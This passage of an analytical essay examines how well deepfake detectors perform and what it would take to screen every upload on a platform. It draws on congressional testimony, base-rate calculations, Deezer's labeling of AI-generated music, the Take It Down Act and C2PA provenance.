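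The closest thing to a comparison over time is between the commercial tools that Chandra and colleagues tested in December 2024 and those that Lin and colleagues tested in September 2025. The highest AUC for images was 90 percent in the earlier test and 96 percent in the later one, while for video it was 79 percent and then 78 percent. The samples were different, and Lin and colleagues had only about 32 genuine images, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the results show no sign of a collapse in detection performance over those nine months.

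Among the commercial tools in the 2025 test, Reality Defender classified 93.5 percent of the images correctly, while four others scored below 65 percent. Several companies advertised accuracy of more than 98 percent. No commercial tool did better on videos than calling every video fake, which would have been right 82 percent of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest video AUC in that test, at 85 percent, but it may not have relied on the videos alone. Lin and colleagues suggested that paid models benefit from retrieving information online. Outside checkers had already verified every file in the collection, so a model that found a published fact-check could be right without detecting any forensic traces in the file.

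These results make Doermann's 85 percent a reasonable rough estimate for the best tools of the period. In December 2024 the leading commercial models were 78 percent accurate on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. His estimate was far too high for the open-source detectors that journalists could download at the time. It may also be too high for video in 2026, but Liang and colleagues did not test commercial detection services, so their results don't show how well the best maintained tools perform on the newest generators.

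The academic detectors in Hasan's and Lin's benchmarks mostly look for patterns in pixels or spatial frequencies. Other methods compare a speaker's mannerisms with genuine recordings or check whether shadows match the lighting. The academic detectors' poor scores do not show that these other methods have stopped working.

When Siwei Lyu wrote in 2026 that looking harder at pixels will not be enough, he was mainly referring to human judgment. He said that newer video models no longer produce the flicker and the warping around the eyes and jawline that used to reveal deepfakes, and that voice clones had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". He still expected the defense to rely partly on forensic tools that combine several kinds of evidence, such as his own laboratory's Deepfake-o-Meter. As its developer, he has a stake in that prediction, but the retraining results give it some support.

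Hany Farid takes a similar position, though he admits that fakes now evade tools he built. He has begun to fail his own tests of telling real media from fake, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), a summary of a New York Times profile. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. Yet he told a class at Berkeley that he was still confident in his abilities when he had time to investigate. He complained that each investigation takes too long. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said, because most of a post's audience sees it almost immediately.

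## Screening every upload, and the measures beyond detection

In 2019, Doermann was confident about judging a single video but not about screening a whole platform. "The problem is doing it at scale," he told Representative Terri Sewell, according to the House Intelligence Committee transcript. He said that examining one video would take 15 or 20 minutes with the right hardware, and that he could typically also find the footage used to make it.

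If people uploaded 100 million files a day to a platform, an illustrative figure, and each file occupied one machine for 15 minutes, the platform would need more than a million machines running around the clock. Faster software could reduce that number, but screening every upload would still differ from analyzing a single video. An analyst usually examines a video because someone already doubts it, and has time to look for the source footage, whereas a screening program mostly processes files that nobody has questioned, nearly all of them genuine.

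### Doermann's proposal for screening at upload

In 2019, Doermann proposed that detectors produce a report on each image or video as it was uploaded. Facebook, which he believed had just hired 30,000 people to review content, would give them the report before they started work on a file. The platform could then put a warning label on a suspicious file even if it left the file up.

He also suggested delaying social media posts. Broadcasters hold back live programs by 7 or 15 seconds, and he saw no reason why posts had to appear instantly. Good Morning America described the purpose as some initial verification before publication. But 15 seconds is far too short for a 15-minute examination, so a platform would need a quick test for every file and a slower one for the few that look suspicious.

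Doermann's idea of sharing signatures, as with malware, applies only to fakes that someone has already identified. A platform can compute a short code from a file's picture or sound and compare it with the codes of known fakes. The code changes very little when someone crops or recompresses the file. This method works equally well whichever generator made the fake. Clint Watts told the committee that companies have a reason to share their lists of known fakes, because manipulators go to whichever platform lets them post and the material spreads from there.

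Doermann wanted the public to have the same tools. He imagined a button next to every post, or every text message with a video attached, that would gather information about where the file came from and whether any organization had vetted it. Representative Denny Heck had described a relative who shared a false story about congressional pensions without checking Snopes, the fact-checking site. Doermann's button would attach the check to the post so that people wouldn't have to look for it.

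Danielle Citron thought filtering in advance was impossible. She also objected that whether a fake is harmful depends on its context. She wanted platforms to take down the doctored Pelosi video but approved of Facebook leaving up a fake video of Mark Zuckerberg, which two British artists had posted to challenge the company's policy. A perfect detector would flag both, so better detection would not resolve this objection. Citron wanted platforms to act once someone reported a video or it went viral. She also wanted Congress to amend Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what users post, so that only companies with reasonable moderation practices would keep the protection.

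Citron's case is strong against automatic blocking but weaker against the rest of Doermann's proposal, since an unreliable detector can still help prioritize files for human review.

Watts proposed that platforms send a video for human review when its sharing suddenly accelerated, for example from 4,000 shares in ten minutes to 16,000 in fifteen. They would also give priority to material that might set off violence or that concerned elections and public officials. Reviewers would see far fewer files this way, but a fake would have reached thousands of people before anyone looked at it.

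### Why 99.9 percent accuracy may not be enough

In 2023 Doermann told Representative Eric Burlison that even with an algorithm that works 99.9 percent of the time, the volume of data makes "the false alarm rates almost prohibitive", according to the House Oversight Committee transcript.

If 0.01 percent of the 100 million daily uploads are fake, there are 10,000 fakes and 99,990,000 genuine files. A detector that catches 99.9 percent of fakes and passes 99.9 percent of genuine files would catch 9,990 of the fakes, but it would also flag 99,990 genuine files, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

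| Share of uploads that are fake | Accuracy on both fake and genuine files | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 9,990 | 99,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 999,000 | 99,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 85% | 8,500 | 14,998,500 | 0.06% |

The detector is the same in the first two rows. What changes is the base rate, the share of all files checked that really are fake. With b for the base rate, F for the detection rate and R for the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

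bF / (bF + (1 − b)R)

If a detector catches nearly all fakes, about half its flags are correct when the share of uploads that are fake equals the share of real uploads it wrongly flags. If fakes are rarer than that, most of its flags are wrong.

Whether this is prohibitive depends on what the platform does with flagged files. With a 99.9 percent accurate detector, deleting them automatically would remove nearly 100,000 genuine files a day. If 30,000 people reviewed the 109,980 flagged files instead, each would check fewer than four a day, which a large company could manage. At 85 percent accuracy, Doermann's estimate for the detectors of 2023, each reviewer would get about 500 files a day, or roughly one a minute, and fewer than one in 1,700 would be fake. His conclusion therefore holds for the detectors he thought existed, but it is too pessimistic about a 99.9 percent accurate detector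 if people review the files it flags.

A second test would help. In the first case, suppose the platform gives the 109,980 flagged files the slow, 15-minute examination, which is also 99.9 percent accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first test. About 9,980 fakes and 100 genuine files would still be flagged, so 99 percent of the flags would be correct. The second stage would need about 1,150 machines instead of a million. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because two detectors trained on similar data will often be wrong about the same files.

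The platform could also raise the score at which it flags a file. If that lowered the detection rate to 50 percent and the false alarm rate to one in 100,000, the detector would catch 5,000 fakes with about 1,000 false alarms. Some detectors may not separate fakes from genuine files well enough to achieve those rates.

Besides wasting a reviewer's time, a false alarm can help wrongdoers dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Citron and the law professor Bobby Chesney coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage wrongdoers gain from such denials. In written testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Sam Gregory of WITNESS reported that these denials were the most common incidents in his organization's work on suspected deepfakes. He added that members of the public who ran real footage through online detectors had sometimes ended up doubting it more. This is a serious objection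 to Doermann's button if it returns only a detector's score, but it matters less if the button also finds the original source.

### "Made with AI" and "deceptive"

Nobody knows the base rate for the internet as a whole, and it depends on what counts as fake. Hany Farid estimates that half of the content people widely view online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Even if he is right, widely viewed posts are a small and unusual sample of uploads. A higher base rate also makes each flag more likely to be correct, but it doesn't reduce the share of people's genuine files that are wrongly flagged. At a base rate of 50 percent, a detector that is 85 percent accurate on both fake and genuine files would be right about 85 percent of the files it flags, but it would still flag 15 percent of genuine files.

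The base rate is high and rising for a platform that wants to label everything made with AI, but much lower for one that wants to find deception. The file may also contain no evidence of deception. Gregory argued that people make the vast majority of synthetic media without malice, so labels should not imply falsehood. He also expected most audiovisual content to involve some AI, which makes a yes-or-no label hard to apply. Meta had this problem in 2024, when photographers complained that it had put "Made with AI" on pictures they had only retouched. The company changed the wording to "AI info".

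In 2023, Burlison suggested a compromise in which platforms would cover deepfakes with a warning users must click through, as they already do with graphic content. Doermann agreed that this was possible, but pointed out that much of the harmful material appears on pay sites or mixed in with other content, where detection is not necessarily the obstacle.

### Where labeling already works

The French music service Deezer comes closer to what Doermann described in 2019 than his later pessimism would suggest was possible. It has run a detector on its catalog since early 2025 and has labeled AI-generated music since June of that year. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). By August it had removed more than 42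 million such tracks from its recommendations.

Deezer's base rate on those days is about 50 percent, thousands of times higher than in the first case above. If Deezer receives 90,000 human-made tracks, a detector with 99.9 percent accuracy would mislabel about 90 of them. At 85 percent accuracy, the detector would mislabel 13,500, so even at this base rate a mediocre detector would be unacceptable to musicians.

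The task is also narrower than finding deepfakes. Deezer looks for tracks that are entirely AI-generated, and its detector covers the most prolific music generators, such as Suno and Udio. The company can add others when it has examples of their output, and Wendel reported progress in recognizing generators without such examples. Suppliers deliver the tracks directly, so the files have probably lost less evidence than a video that people have reposted many times.

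Deezer leaves labeled tracks available, which makes mistakes easier to reverse. It keeps them out of recommendations and editorial playlists, and planned to let users hide them from search results by the end of 2026. It also looks for manipulated streams and withholds royalties for them. Fully AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those tracks' streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. The company thus uses a track's sound to decide whether it is AI-generated and listening patterns to detect fraud. A social network has no equally convenient second signal for whether a political video is deceptive.

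All of these figures come from Deezer, which has a commercial interest in its detector because it has licensed the technology to other companies since January 2026 (Deezer, 2026). The 42 million is a count of what the detector flagged, so it includes any human-made tracks flagged by mistake.

Deezer has also released a public tool that checks playlists from other streaming services, much like Doermann's button. Listeners seem to need it, since nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026) in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. In the survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. Four in five respondents also wanted labels on music that artists had made with some help from AI. Those labels would be much harder to provide, because someone would have to decide how much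 help counts.

The evidence from video and social platforms is thinner. YouTube, Meta and TikTok were taking steps to label AI content in 2025, but Spotify was not, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). A year later, Veltman reported in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) that fake clips of late-night hosts such as Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart were spreading on social media. This does not prove that labeling failed, because labeled clips can also spread. To measure how well the labels work, someone would have to upload known fakes and genuine videos and count the mistakes on each.

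### Incentives, consent and education

Doermann did not expect platforms to solve the problem voluntarily. He told Burlison in 2023 that clicks sell advertising, and that it is very difficult to convince companies to remove legal material for which they cannot be held responsible. By this reasoning, a more accurate detector would change little by itself, because a company that profits from a fake has no reason to remove it.

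At the 2023 hearing, Mace noted that an existing federal law let people sue over the publication of real intimate images but not sexual deepfakes. Doermann called for comprehensive laws that would also cover fakes showing people in other compromising situations. In his written statement, he asked for stronger privacy and consent laws to stop others from using a person's face or voice without permission. Consent is a better test than authenticity for this kind of harm. In a typical face swap, he explained, the body comes from a real pornographic film and only the face is fake. He suggested that partial image searches could find the source material, and that platforms should confirm the consent of the people shown before such a video spreads.

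Congress has since acted on part of this with the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements for platforms.

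This procedure resembles the one Citron recommended in 2019, since the platform acts after a report. It also avoids the base-rate problem, because the victim identifies the file and no detector has to search for it among millions of others. The duty to remove copies gives platforms a reason to use the signature matching that Doermann proposed. But a video can spread widely within 48 hours, as the Pelosi video did.

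Doermann put public education "first and foremost" among his recommendations at the 2023 hearing, and wanted schools to teach media literacy and critical thinking. His written statement said the aim was to help people recognize deepfakes. Gregory told the same hearing that it was unreasonable to expect individuals to do this, and that advice such as looking for six-fingered hands would not help in the long run. In his spoken remarks, Doermann set a more realistic goal, that people should know deepfakes exist and avoid passing them on. Watts had suggested in 2019 that people learn to ask who made something and where the outlet is based, which remains useful however realistic fake images become. Watts worried most about older people, who had started using social media late.

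Doermann also asked for continued research funding. Representative Gerry Connolly called money for DARPA and the National Science Foundation "critical" to better detection tools, according to FedScoop's *AI deepfake detection requires NSF and DARPA funding and new legislation*. Connolly asked Doermann what he would fund if he were back at DARPA, and Doermann chose AI systems that can explain their decisions, along with trust and safety. A detector that could show why it flagged each upload would help a reviewer with hundreds of flags to check.

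### The case for provenance

Provenance is a record attached to a file of how it was made and edited. Mounir Ibrahim, an executive at Truepic, which sells this technology, told Burlison that a detector examines a file afterwards, whereas a provenance system records its origin when the file is created. Ibrahim had been a US diplomat in Damascus at the start of the Arab Spring, where he watched protesters risk their lives to film violence. He later saw governments at the United Nations dismiss similar images as fake. He saw provenance mainly as a way to protect genuine pictures from the liar's dividend.

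Truepic belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which publishes an open standard. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records details such as when and how it made the file. It then computes a code, called a hash, from the content and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. If someone has changed the file without recording the change, the hash no longer matches the content.

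Gregory's organization also belongs to the coalition, but he supported provenance only with conditions. He said the record should show how a file was made but not who made it, because governments could use people's identities for surveillance. He also said people who film real events should be free to leave provenance off. He warned against treating the record as proof that the content is true, because a state broadcaster can attach flawless credentials to propaganda and a citizen journalist may avoid them for safety.

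When Representative William Timmons proposed requiring the makers of deepfakes to disclose them, Doermann replied that people already doing worse things would not follow such a rule. This is a strong objection to relying on the makers of harmful fakes to label their own work, but a weaker one to voluntary credentials for genuine footage, since a photographer who wants people to believe a picture has a reason to add credentials to it.

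His other reservation was that people can forge the marks. He was referring to metadata and camera fingerprints, which have no secret key to protect them. A cryptographic signature is much harder to imitate, but someone can still trick the device that signs. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer got it to sign an image from another camera. Even a valid signature only confirms what the device recorded, which could be a deepfake shown on a screen.

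The C2PA standard has nevertheless reached ordinary consumers through Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, which attach its credentials to photos taken with their camera app. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. People who use AI professionally must disclose any deepfakes they make with it, with lighter rules for art and satire. The 2024 law set August 2, 2026, as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

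Such rules work best on large companies. Gregory noted that anyone running an open-source generator can delete the line of code that adds its invisible watermark. People who want to hide a file's origin can therefore still produce unmarked files, and Gregory wrote that detection tools remain necessary for these.
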